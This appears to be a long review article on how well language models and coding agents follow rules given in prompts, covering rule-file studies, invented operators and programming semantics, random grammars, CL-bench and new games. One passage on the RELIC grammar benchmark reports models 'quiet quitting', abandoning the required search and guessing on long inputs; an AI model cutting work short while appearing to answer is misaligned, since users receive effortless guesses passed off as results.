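Adherence fell most steeply in the dashboard's component files, which define reusable parts of the interface. It was 98% for the first three functions of a session, 66% for the 4th to 15th, and 14% for the 16th to 23rd. In the login task, adherence in component files fell from 90% to 55% and then recovered to 84%. Adherence stayed high in page and layout files.

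In about two-thirds of the sessions with the rule, the agent omitted the comment at least once, and the median first omission was at the fourth function. In those sessions, 55% of the functions after the first omission still had the comment, so the agents did not simply abandon the rule.

The decline is some evidence against priming as the main explanation for compliance. Every comment the agent writes adds another copy of "// @tracked" to its context, so if exposure were producing the comments, they should become more common over the session. In the dashboard components, they became much rarer. However, functions without the comment also accumulate, and the agent might copy that pattern instead.

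McMillan designed the study to test whether the file's layout affects adherence, and found no detectable effect. Adherence was between 60.0% and 67.7% for files of 25 to 500 lines, and between 61.8% and 67.7% for five positions in a 250-line file. The position results do not rule out effects smaller than about six percentage points.

Even a contradictory rule made almost no difference. In some sessions, a second file banned comments inside function bodies unless they were documentation. Read literally, this ban conflicted with the "// @tracked" rule, but adherence to that rule was 64.1% with the ban and 63.7% without it. The agent may have treated the required comment as an exception to a general ban, as a programmer might, or given priority to the main file. It may also have ignored the ban. Counting its other comments with and without the ban would help distinguish these explanations.

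An agent's remarks about the rule did not reliably show whether it would follow it. The agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction in only 9.7% of sessions, and 28% of the functions in those sessions lacked the comment.

### Mentioning the words without requiring them

Zimmerman and colleagues' experiment with invented languages includes the control that the "// @tracked" study lacks. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from a list of rare pairs, for plain stories, English stories written after seeing the list, and stories in a language built from it. GPT-4o's share was low in the English stories written after seeing the list, which was typical of the post-trained models.

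| Model | Text measured | Plain story | Pairs only shown | Pairs required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | cleaned or full | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | cleaned | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| OLMo 2 | full | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 with thinking | cleaned | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3 with thinking | full | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 without thinking | full | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3, base model | full | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

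The full outputs can include text around the story. For Qwen3 with thinking, that text includes its reasoning, which is in ordinary English and so dilutes the rare pairs. Exposure appears much more important for this model in the full outputs, where the rise from mere mention is 40% as large as the rise from the instruction, than in the cleaned stories, where it is only 3% as large.

Mentioning the pairs raised their use in every model, including Llama. Llama's medians do not show this because most of its stories in both English conditions contained none of the pairs. A measure called Cliff's delta compares whole sets of outputs:

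delta = Pr(X > Y) − Pr(X < Y)

Delta compares the rates in outputs from two conditions. It is 0 if neither condition tends to produce higher rates, and 1 if every output in the first condition has a higher rate than every output in the second. For Llama, delta was 0.32 between the mention and plain conditions, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), and 0.13 between the instruction and mention conditions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). For the other models, delta between the instruction and mention conditions was between 0.94 and 1.

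Four of the five models used the pairs heavily only when the prompt included the instruction, which is strong evidence that the content of the prompt mattered, and not just the letters it contained. Llama hardly used the pairs even when the prompt required them, so its result does not show that priming can produce compliance.

The experiment has several limitations. A copying error made two of the three prompts in the mention condition identical, so the researchers tested only two wordings of it. This weakens the evidence that the result holds across phrasings, but it could hardly explain gaps of 35 to 70 points. The models are also several generations old. Finally, the mention prompt asked for a story in ordinary English, which discourages use of the pairs. Exposure might have a larger effect in a prompt that left the choice of language open.

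### Replacing the rule with neutral text

To measure the effect of each coding rule, Zhu has a model write two programs per round, one with the full set of rules and one with neutral text in place of the tested rule. A checker determines whether each program satisfies that rule. Zhu uses the results to estimate adherence and incremental effect. The test runs for at least three rounds and at most 30, stopping once it can classify both with 80% confidence. The two classifications combine into five states.

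| A | B | State | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 80% | above 20 points | adopted | the model usually complies, and the rule is a reason why |
| above 80% | within 20 points of zero | redundant | the model would mostly comply anyway |
| below 80% | above 20 points | underpowered | the rule has an effect but is not reliable |
| below 80% | within 20 points of zero | inert | the model often fails, and the rule makes little difference |
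| any | below −20 points | adverse | the rule makes its own violation more likely |

If the test reaches 30 rounds without enough confidence, it leaves the rule unclassified. By these thresholds, most requests for politeness would be redundant, and "// @tracked" would be underpowered for Sonnet 4.6, because both its adherence and its effect were 67.7%.

The label "redundant" can be misleading for rules that models usually satisfy by default. If N is the pass rate with neutral text, then:

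B = A − N ≤ 1 − N

A rule with an N of 85% cannot have an effect above 15 points, so it can never count as adopted, even if it prevents every violation. The share of violations prevented would be more informative for such rules.

Zhu also compared neutral replacement with deletion on ten rules. The two methods agreed on six, which was no better than chance given how often each method produced each result. Ten rules are too few to show that the methods generally disagree, but the comparison is a reason not to treat them as interchangeable. The choice probably matters little for "// @tracked", because an agent has no reason to write it under either control.

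### Rules that the user has withdrawn

The main experiments in the same paper test how models behave after a user cancels a rule. The rule's words remain in the conversation, but the model should no longer act on them, so the design resembles a mention condition. Each conversation included a request for a short Python program and two, five or eight arbitrary rules, each requiring an extra, empty function. The user withdrew one rule before the model wrote the program.

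When unrelated messages separated the rules from the withdrawal, Qwen3-8B still included the unwanted function in 1.1% of programs with two rules, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Occasionally a model included the function directly below a comment stating that it had been removed. Larger models did much better. Qwen3-Max never included the function in 600 programs, and neither did Kimi K2.7 Code in 594.

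The function's name may have primed Qwen3-8B to fail. The model may also have followed the original rule and missed its withdrawal, which would mean it used the content of one instruction but not the other. Other rules of the same kind remained in force, which may have made it harder to leave one function out.

A separate experiment with Qwen3-8B tested whether a reminder would help, and included an irrelevant note as a placebo.

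| Change to the conversation | Programs with the unwanted function |
|---|---|
| No change | 13.5% |
| Add an irrelevant note of similar length | 14.0% |
| Add a one-sentence note that the user withdrew the rule | 8.7% |
| Add a note that states what to do instead | 4.7% |
| Replace the conversation with a list of the current rules | 0 of 378 |

The note about the withdrawal did better than the placebo by 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 9.0), which suggests that its content mattered, not just the presence of another sentence. The evidence is not overwhelming, since one of the stricter tests of the note against no change gave a borderline result (p = 0.083). The list of current rules was the most effective change, perhaps because it removed the cancelled rule's wording altogether. But it also led to more programs that the checker could not read (6.0%, compared with 0.2% for the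 unchanged conversation).

The failures come from one small model writing Python from prompts in Chinese, so they may be more or less frequent in other settings. But a study of any reminder could easily reuse the placebo design by putting an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the same place.

### Replacing expert rules with random ones

Another control keeps the rule file but fills it with rules that nobody chose for the task. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 679 rule files from GitHub and tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems where a solution succeeds if it passes the project's tests. They selected 58 problems that the agent had solved once or twice in three attempts without rules, because rules could more easily change the outcome on these than on very easy or very hard problems.

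| Rule file | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Expert rules | 63.8% |
| Three random files from GitHub | 63.8% |
| Popular files from GitHub | 60.3% |
| Popular files with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
| Rules for the same area of programming | 56.9% |
| Rules for a different area of programming | 58.6% |
| CLAUDE.md files in their original format | 56.9% |

The 13.8-point gain from expert rules divides as follows:

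expert − none = (random − none) + (expert − random) = 13.8 + 0

On these figures, the whole gain came from having rules, whatever their quality. Zhang and colleagues call this context priming and suggest that a file of instructions makes the agent work more carefully, largely regardless of the file's contents.

The gain is uncertain. It amounts to eight problems out of 58, and no rule file did significantly better than the baseline. The paper's main evidence is that all seven files beat the baseline, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But all seven comparisons use the same baseline run, so one unlucky run would make every file look helpful. A second experiment on the same problems gives some evidence that this happened. The agent solved 60.3% without rules, averaged over three runs. Against that baseline, expert and random rules gained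 only 3.5 points, the popular files gained nothing, and the other four types did slightly worse than no rules.

In a further experiment with 35 problems, the agent solved 65.7% with all 18 expert rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% across runs with no rules. The safest conclusion is that expert rules had no detectable advantage over random ones, and that neither kind was clearly better than having no rules.

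Random rules are also a weaker control than neutral text because they still have content. A file drawn from GitHub may contain sensible advice about testing, and shuffling a file's sentences leaves most of its rules intact. If random and expert files share useful advice, equal scores do not show that advice is irrelevant. The researchers propose a sharper test that compares full files with a single general sentence, such as an instruction to follow best practices.

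Some of their own results also suggest that a rule's content matters. They removed the 18 rules one at a time, and removing a ban on refactoring unrelated code lowered the success rate by 20 points. Seven removals changed the success rate by more than five points. The three that lowered it were all removals of bans, and the four that raised it were all removals of rules requiring an action. If only the presence of a rule file mattered, removing one rule in 18 should have made hardly any difference.

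This evidence is not strong either. The result for the refactoring ban is significant on its own (p = 0.016) but not after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. The pattern of bans and required actions disappears if only changes of at least ten points count, and a test with no cut-off gives p of about 0.13.

### Rule files with no clear benefit

A larger evaluation, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), found no general improvement from rule files. It tested OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and Alibaba's Qwen Code with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agents worked on 300 problems from popular projects and 138 from less familiar projects whose developers had written their own files of instructions and project information.

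Compared with having no file, model-generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on the popular projects and two points on the others. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developer-written files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also increased costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets of problems.

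The agents nevertheless followed many of the instructions. They ran more tests when they had a file, and they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per problem when the file mentioned it but fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one project, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. These comparisons isolate the effect of an instruction less well than those for "// @tracked", because projects whose files mention uv are probably more likely to be set up for it, and merely naming a tool may encourage its use. But the differences are large, and they help explain why costs rose while success rates did not. The agents spent extra steps following the files' instructions, which seldom determined whether their code passed the tests.

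### Task success and rule-specific output

Zhang and colleagues measured a different outcome from McMillan, so their results need not conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that random and expert rules produced the same success rate. McMillan found that removing one particular rule from the prompt, along with the file that contained it, eliminated "// @tracked" completely.

A coding agent tries to write working code whether or not a file tells it to, and it already knows most of what expert rules recommend. The rules can therefore have little effect on success even if the agent follows them all. Their effects could also cancel out, if one rule prevents a careless change and another wastes time. Context priming, if it exists, could also help an agent pass tests by making it more careful. But general care cannot lead an agent to write "// @tracked" at the start of each function, because nothing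 in the task calls for that comment. The prompt has to supply both the comment and its placement.

Success rates are therefore a poor measure of whether an agent follows rules. An agent that runs the project's tests because a file requires it gets the same score as one that would have run them anyway. To find out whether random and expert rules influence the agent differently, researchers would have to check each rule separately, for example by counting how often the agent refactors unrelated code with and without a rule against it.

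Data from the "// @tracked" sessions support this explanation. McMillan also recorded the share of the project's tests that each session's code passed. After accounting for differences between tasks, this share had no detectable relationship with how consistently the agent added the comment, as one would expect if agents could follow an irrelevant rule without getting better or worse at the task. However, the estimate is imprecise and compares only sessions that had the rule, so the rule could still have a moderate effect on code quality.

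To test the explanation, researchers could give an agent the same problems with each of four files of equal length. The files would contain neutral text, random rules, random rules that mention "// @tracked" without requiring it, and random rules that require it. The researchers would record how many problems the agent solved and how many functions had the comment. If the explanation is right, the agent should have similar success rates with the last three files, but add the comment to a large share of functions only with the last. If it added the comment almost as often when the file only mentioned it, exposure to the comment would account for much of the compliance that McMillan measured.

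## Invented operators, grammars and laws

To follow a rule such as "begin each function with // @tracked", a model only has to remember it and apply it in the right place. The rules of a legal code, a grammar or a programming language work together, so a model has to find the ones that apply, put them in the right order and feed the result of one into the next. Researchers have invented systems like these to test whether models can work out answers that depend on several rules.

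### An operator worked by hand

The following example is hypothetical. A prompt asks for the value of 5 + 3 + 9 under three rules:

1. If the number before + is larger than the number after it, double the first number and subtract the second.
2. Otherwise, multiply the two numbers.
3. Work from left to right.

The first step is 5 + 3. Since 5 is larger than 3, rule 1 applies and gives 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. The second step is 7 + 9. Since 7 is smaller than 9, rule 2 applies and gives 7 × 9 = 63. A model that ignored the rules and added as usual would answer 17.

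| Answer | Likely method |
|---|---|
| 63 | followed all three rules |
| 17 | added as usual |
| 5 | used rule 1 in both steps |
| 135 | worked from right to left |

The question has to use numbers for which rule 2 and ordinary addition give different answers. The expression 2 + 2 would be useless, because both give 4.

Replacing + with ◇ in the prompt would leave the correct answer at 63 but remove the familiar meaning that conflicts with the rules. A model that answers 63 with ◇ and 17 with + can evidently apply the rules, but falls back on the usual meaning of +. If it fails with both symbols, it is probably having trouble choosing the rules or doing the arithmetic.

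### Five kinds of invented rule

Ma, Du and colleagues wrote 125 rules and ten questions about each for *KOR-Bench* (2024). They adapted many of the rules from textbooks and puzzle websites, changing them so that the new versions would be unlikely to appear in training data. The questions are divided equally among five types.

| Type | What the rules define | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
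|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | new mathematical symbols | 86.0% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| Logic | altered systems of logic | 52.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% |
| Cipher | altered ways of encrypting text | 42.8% | 33.2% | 82.8% |
| Puzzle | number, word and grid puzzles | 16.8% | 14.8% | 36.8% |
| Counterfactual | the facts of a fictional world | 92.0% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| All | | 58.0% | 59.0% | 72.9% |

These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Even these models could use a new operator in most cases. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, was hardly better than the others at operators but got about twice as many ciphers right as GPT-4o. This suggests that the ciphers were hard mainly because they required many steps.

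Ma and colleagues confirmed part of this by dividing five difficult ciphers into steps and testing other models on each step. The models rarely made mistakes when encoding text or splitting it into parts, but they failed almost every time when rotating text, or when filling in and reading out characters under set conditions. Small models often skipped the procedure and gave "Hello World", a stock phrase from programming lessons, as the decoded message.

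The counterfactual questions test habit more directly, because the right answer in the fictional world differs from the one in real life. GPT-4o got 8.0% of these questions wrong and gave the real-life answer on 4.8%, so habit may explain more than half of its errors. The high scores are harder to interpret, because Ma and colleagues took the worlds from 25 existing films, games and other works. A model may have known some of them from its training and answered without using the prompt.

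Ma and colleagues also ran an "only questions" test, which gave models the same questions without the rules. They report that models often failed for lack of information, and improved when given three solved examples from which they could infer the rule. The test provides a baseline for measuring how much the rules change the scores, which many benchmarks of output rules lack.

That effect has to be calculated separately for each type of question. Without the rules, a model can only guess the value of an expression with an undefined symbol, so almost all of the score on such questions must come from the rules. A multiple-choice question about a well-known film is much easier to answer without them. An average over all five types could show a large effect even if the rules made little difference on the counterfactual questions.

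Another experiment put two or three rules in the prompt with a single question, so the model also had to pick out what was relevant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 45.2% of these questions correctly and GPT-4o 31.2%, both well below their scores with one rule. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell further, from 52.2% to 16.0%. The two sets of questions were not exactly matched, but drops this large suggest that choosing among rules is itself substantially difficult.

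### Familiar symbols with new meanings

Rules in ordinary language can be ambiguous, so a wrong answer may come from a reasonable misreading. This can affect both KOR-Bench and RuleBench. *Beyond Instruction Following* (Sun et al., 2024) introduced RuleBench to test how well models follow inferential rules, which state what follows when certain conditions hold.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, reduced the ambiguity by using mathematical notation. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, gives a model a program in a small version of the language C and formal rules for what every symbol does. The model has to work out the final value of each variable, and its answer for a program counts as correct only if all the values are right.

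The researchers first checked that the models could read the notation, by asking them to match formal rules to descriptions in English. Most models scored close to 100%. The researchers then changed the symbols in two ways:

- In the swapped version, familiar symbols exchange meanings. For example, + means subtract and − means add, while < and > trade places.
- In the rare-script version, letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models seldom encounter, replace the familiar symbols and keywords.

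A short hypothetical program illustrates the difference. It sets i to 3, then subtracts 1 from i while i > 0, so it normally ends with i at 0. In the swapped version, i > 0 means i is less than 0. This is false at the start, so the loop never runs and i stays at 3. In the rare-script version, the program looks strange but still ends with i at 0.

The swapped symbols have new meanings that conflict with a model's habits, whereas the rare letters are close to neutral. The table shows the share of programs that some of the models got right. People wrote the programs, which have a median length of 19 lines. The rules use small-step notation, which has a separate rule for each tiny part of a calculation.

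| Model | Usual symbols, no rules given | Usual symbols, with rules | Swapped symbols | Rare script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 75% | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

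When programs use the usual symbols, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used the rules. GPT-5-mini got every program right without the rules, presumably because it already knew what the symbols meant in C.

The swapped symbols made a much greater difference. Thimmaiah and colleagues summarise the losses from changed meanings and more complex programs as up to 40 to 60 points, but some individual losses are larger, such as the DeepSeek model's 92-point fall when the symbols were swapped. The prompts contained the same symbols and were just as long, so neither length nor tokenisation can explain the fall. The same model got 77% right in the rare script, so it could also apply many of the rules. Habit is the best explanation for most of the difference.

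Telling a model to reason step by step did not help it override the symbols' usual meanings. Without that instruction, Llama 3.3 70B got 25% of the programs right with the usual symbols and 5% with the swapped ones. With it, the figures were 77% and 2%. The model became better at running programs, but apparently still gave the symbols their usual meanings.

Part of the loss could come from a difference in difficulty, since swapping symbols can change how long a program runs, as in the example with i. The swapped programs were still solvable, as Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98% of them right. To measure the role of habit more precisely, researchers could check which wrong answers are right under the symbols' usual meanings, as Lin and colleagues scored Sokoban answers by the old commands. Such answers would almost certainly come from habit.

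A failure with swapped symbols also doesn't prove that a model can't override its habit. QwQ 32B got only 7% of the swapped programs right in the table, but 71% when the researchers wrote the rules in K, another formal notation with fewer and broader rules. o3-mini did better with small-step rules (63%) than with K (41%). The form of the rules may therefore determine whether a model follows them, as it did when *Code over Words* rewrote game rules as variable assignments.

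### New symbols, longer prompts and longer programs

The rare script lowered scores less than the swap did for most models, but its effect is harder to explain. The letters are unfamiliar, and each can take up several tokens. The median length of the short programs rose from 81 tokens to 142, so the longer prompts could have caused some of the errors.

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether extra tokens had caused the drop in score by replacing the letters with other symbols that GPT-4o-mini processes as single tokens. If the extra tokens had been the cause, the score should have recovered.

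| GPT-4o-mini | Rare script | Single-token symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Small-step rules | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Small-step rules, step-by-step reasoning | 21.8% | 19.3% |
| K rules | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| K rules, step-by-step reasoning | 18.1% | 16.9% |

The scores fell slightly instead, so the number of tokens was probably not the main cause of this model's failures. The evidence comes from only one fairly weak model, whose scores had little room to fall. Its rare-script scores with step-by-step reasoning also differ from those in the main experiment (27% with small-step rules and 38% with K), which makes the comparison less reliable.

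For the strongest models, the rare script hardly mattered on short programs but mattered much more on long ones. People wrote the shortest programs, a language model translated the middle set from C++, and an automatic generator produced the longest, which contain deeply nested loops and conditions. The following scores are for small-step rules.

| Median length | GPT-5-mini: usual | GPT-5-mini: swapped | GPT-5-mini: rare | Gemini 2.5 Pro: usual | Gemini 2.5 Pro: swapped | Gemini 2.5 Pro: rare |
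|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 lines | 100% | 79% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 106 lines | 95% | 65% | 90% | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| 794 lines | 55% | 17% | 23% | 69% | 39% | 47% |

With the usual symbols, Gemini's accuracy was 30 percentage points lower on the longest programs than on the shortest, so invented meanings did not cause this drop. On the longest programs, swapping the symbols lowered accuracy by another 30 points, and using the rare script instead lowered it by 22. The extra tokens are a serious alternative explanation for the 22-point drop, because the rare script raised the median program length from 9,183 tokens to 19,016. The single-token test covered only the short programs, so it does not establish how much of that drop came from the unfamiliar symbols.

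A good score in the rare script is also slightly weaker evidence of rule-following than a good score with swapped symbols. The rare-script programs do the same things as ordinary ones, so a model might guess from a symbol's position that it means "less than". That guess would usually be wrong with swapped symbols.

### Writing out every step

Another task tested whether models applied the rules throughout, which a correct final value does not show. The models had to write a complete trace of each short program, naming the rules used at every step and the value of every variable after that step. Only four of the 11 models produced any fully correct traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 35%.

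Gemini scored 35% with both the swapped symbols and the rare script, and 32% with the usual symbols, so the main difficulty must have been something other than reliance on habit, probably the number of steps. The median short program takes 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently, would complete about 36% of 20-step traces without an error (0.95²⁰).

Habit affected some of the other models. With K rules, o3-mini wrote correct traces for 19% of programs with the usual symbols and 3% with swapped ones. In a simpler task, where it had to name the rules for a single statement, its score fell from 93% to 65%. The model had to carry almost nothing from one step to the next in that task, so the swapped meanings seem to have interfered with how it chose the rules.

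### Random grammars

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models combine rules when none of the symbols has a familiar meaning. They generated random context-free grammars, which are lists of rules for replacing one symbol with others until only words remain. The model reads a grammar and a string of made-up words and decides whether the grammar can produce the string.

In a simple grammar, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and B becomes E F. C, D, E and F become the words t43, t51, t66 and t72. This grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". Larger grammars have several possible replacements for each symbol, so the model has to try combinations until it finds one that produces the string or rules them all out.

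The benchmark has 200 grammars with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two, and strings of up to 50 words. The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1-mini with 63.4% and o4-mini with 59.2%. GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%, and the small open models scored 48 to 49%, just below the 50% that guessing would give.

These averages combine easy and very hard cases. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rules, so it dropped about as much from 10 rules to 100 as from 1 to 10. With close to 500 rules, every model was at or below chance. Accuracy also fell as strings got longer, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 words, depending on the model.

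Some models also became biased toward one answer. As strings grew longer, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly answered that the grammar could produce them, and at 50 words they gave that answer almost every time. GPT-4.1 usually gave the opposite answer. It correctly rejected most of the impossible strings, but this was poor evidence that it used the grammar, because it also rejected most of the possible ones.

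To find out how the models reached their answers, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. GPT-5 counted reasoning as rule-based if the model tried to derive the string or to prove that no derivation existed. The models often did this for short strings. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, tried the possible ways of dividing a five-word string and found a complete derivation. As the strings grew longer, the models relied more on shortcuts, such as judging a string by its length. One model correctly rejected a string, but only because the string lacked a word that was not in the grammar.

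The amount of reasoning also suggests that the models stopped applying the rules. A standard method for solving these problems takes an amount of work that grows as follows:

work ∝ G × ℓ³

In the formula, G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. As the strings grew longer, all five OpenAI models wrote more tokens only up to a fairly short string length, peaked at about a tenth of their token limit, and then wrote fewer. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". OpenAI does not publish the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so for those two models the shift to guessing is inferred from the number of tokens. Guessing is the more likely explanation because accuracy also fell as the strings grew longer. However, the formula describes the hardest cases, and a model can sometimes reject a long string quickly by finding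 two neighbouring words that no rules could put together.

The models could often describe a valid method, so their failures do not seem to come from misunderstanding the task. Training two small Gemma 3 models on grammars, strings and correct answers did not significantly improve their accuracy. Derivations might have been more useful, but the training did not include any.

Familiar meanings cannot explain these failures, because words such as t43 have none. The task is hard because it requires searching through many combinations of rules. Success is also only partly informative, since recognising strings is a textbook problem in computer science and a model may be applying a known method to new rules. Even then, the model is using the content of the rules, because the same method gives different answers for different grammars.

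### Fictional laws and technical manuals

Laws and manuals combine many rules with definitions, exceptions and irrelevant detail. CL-bench tests whether models can learn from such documents. Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released it in February 2026. It has 500 documents and 1,899 tasks. The documents include the legal system of an imaginary country, the rules of new games, invented programming languages and the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. Experts spent about 20 hours preparing each document and its tasks.

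To keep models from relying on what they already knew, the experts invented material, altered real material (such as historical events or scientific definitions), or chose recent and obscure sources. The overall score combines rules that may conflict with what a model has learned, such as altered definitions, with rules that may not, such as invented laws. Some of the material is real, so some models may have seen it before.

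When CL-bench was released, the ten models tested solved 17.2% of its tasks on average. GPT-5.1 solved the most, 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, while DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fewest, 13.2%. More capable models have appeared since. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, takes its CL-bench results from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

| Category | Example | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
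|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | judge a case under fictional law | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| Rule systems | apply the rules of a new game | 23.7% | 19.0% |
| Procedures | plan a drone delivery from the manual | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| Discovery and simulation | infer a law from experimental data | 18.1% | 15.1% |

The last category was the hardest for every model, perhaps because the model often has to infer the rules from data in the documents. Even when the rules are explicit, performance depends heavily on how the task uses them. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that mainly required finding and applying specific legal provisions. They did much worse when they had to advise on a legal dispute by identifying the parties, weighing the evidence and reasoning from legal principles. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on these tasks.

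Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and many answers had more than one. Between 55% and 66% ignored something relevant in the document, 60% to 66% used its content incorrectly, and 33% to 46% broke a format instruction. The models that solved more tasks tended to ignore the document less often, but they misused it about as often as the others. Better models therefore seem to overlook fewer rules, without making proportionately fewer mistakes in applying them. A model that ignores part of a document may have left out a required step rather than relied on habit.

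### What strict scoring does to the results

The CL-bench percentages are low partly because an answer counts as solving a task only if it meets every one of the task's yes-or-no criteria, which lowers scores just as it does for long lists of rules. The experts wrote 31,607 criteria, an average of 16.6 per task. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently, would solve only about 17% of tasks with 16.6 criteria (0.9¹⁶·⁶), which is almost exactly the average score at release.

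That does not mean the models met 90% of the criteria. *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)*, a page on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists both kinds of score for six systems based on GPT-5-mini, which solved 12% to 26% of tasks and met 51% to 63% of the criteria. If the best system had met each criterion independently of the others, it would have solved fewer than one task in 1,000. It solved about one in four, so it must tend to meet or miss a task's criteria together. This makes sense, because misunderstanding a law can spoil every later part of an answer.

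If the share of criteria is an average over tasks, the best system still met about half of the criteria on the tasks it failed:

(63.4 − 26) ÷ (100 − 26) ≈ 51%

Two of the other systems met almost the same share of criteria, 54.5% and 54.6%, but one solved 14% of the tasks and the other 20%. The solve rates are all even whole numbers, which suggests a sample of only about 50 tasks, so this difference may be three tasks. Still, strict scoring can make systems look more different than their overall compliance does.

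The strict score does not show when a model has followed part of the manual, as happened in one of the drone tasks. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the function because it was not in the manual. But it left out the required airspace request, and its plan did not include the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria and scored zero, which is reasonable for someone who needs a safe flight plan.

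Errors by the judge can matter too. GPT-5.1 decided whether answers met the criteria, and human reviewers found it more than 90% accurate on 100 answers. An error rate of several per cent is large compared with a solve rate of 17%. If the judge wrongly passed 5% of the answers that should have failed, those mistakes would account for about a quarter of the tasks counted as solved.

Dou and colleagues also tested a model without the documents, and it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. This is good evidence that almost all of the solve rate comes from having the documents. But strict scoring also lowers the baseline. Without the manual, a model might still write its plan in the right format and refuse to bypass a safety check, yet fail the task because it did not know a required function's name. Comparing the share of criteria met with and without each document would show more precisely how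 much of an answer came from the document's rules.

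## Newly invented games

Newly invented games, some of which appear among CL-bench's documents, test whether a model keeps using the rules it has read. A model can judge a case under a fictional law by applying the rules once, but in a game it has to apply them at every turn, to a position that both players keep changing. A move that was legal two turns ago may be illegal now, so repeating an earlier answer does not work for long. A program can referee every move, so researchers get dozens of checks from one set of rules.

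Most game benchmarks report how often a model wins, but winning also requires strategy. A person can follow the rules of chess perfectly and lose every game. The share of a model's moves that are legal is a better measure of adherence, because it does not depend on how good the moves are.

### Legal moves and good moves

*Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026) measured both in hexfolk, a new strategy game. Two players expand across an island of hexagonal tiles, and one wins by capturing the other's capital or having the higher score after 30 rounds. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, read the rules and the position. In one version they had to write a move themselves, and in the other they chose from a numbered list of legal moves. One of their opponents picked legal moves at random.

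| Model | How it chose | Invalid moves | Wins against random play | Losses against random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | wrote a move | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Ministral 3B | wrote a move | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | picked from the list | 0% | 10% | 74% |
| Ministral 3B | picked from the list | 0% | 2% | 94% |

Ministral's win rate was almost equally poor in both versions, although it hardly ever made a valid move without the list and never made an invalid one with it. With the list, the models lost partly because they took so few actions, averaging 0.9 and 0.4 per turn before ending it, compared with 2.8 for the random player. Because the list allowed only legal moves, their perfect legality is not evidence that they followed the rules.

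Attempts to train a unit in an occupied city made up 75% of Llama's invalid moves and 43% of Ministral's, even though the prompt included the rule that the city had to be empty. An invalid move ended the turn and left the city occupied, so a model could make the same mistake turn after turn. The models clearly failed to apply this rule, but the 98% figure does not mean that they failed to apply 98% of the rules.

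A high share of legal moves can also mislead. Ending the turn is always legal in hexfolk, so a model that only ended its turns would make no illegal moves, without using any other rule. The share also depends on which rules apply in the positions tested. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gave models positions from the board game Ludo along with its rules. Qwen-Plus made illegal moves only 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the dice would have taken a piece past the finish. The much weaker Qwen-2.5-7B made illegal moves about 40% of the time overall, but none when it had rolled a six and only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving an existing one.

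### Familiar rules in unfamiliar positions

A legal move in a well-known game does not prove that a model applied the rules, because the model may have reproduced a common move memorized from a similar position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested this in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* by asking models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from playing ten random legal moves on each side. For the rest, a program placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

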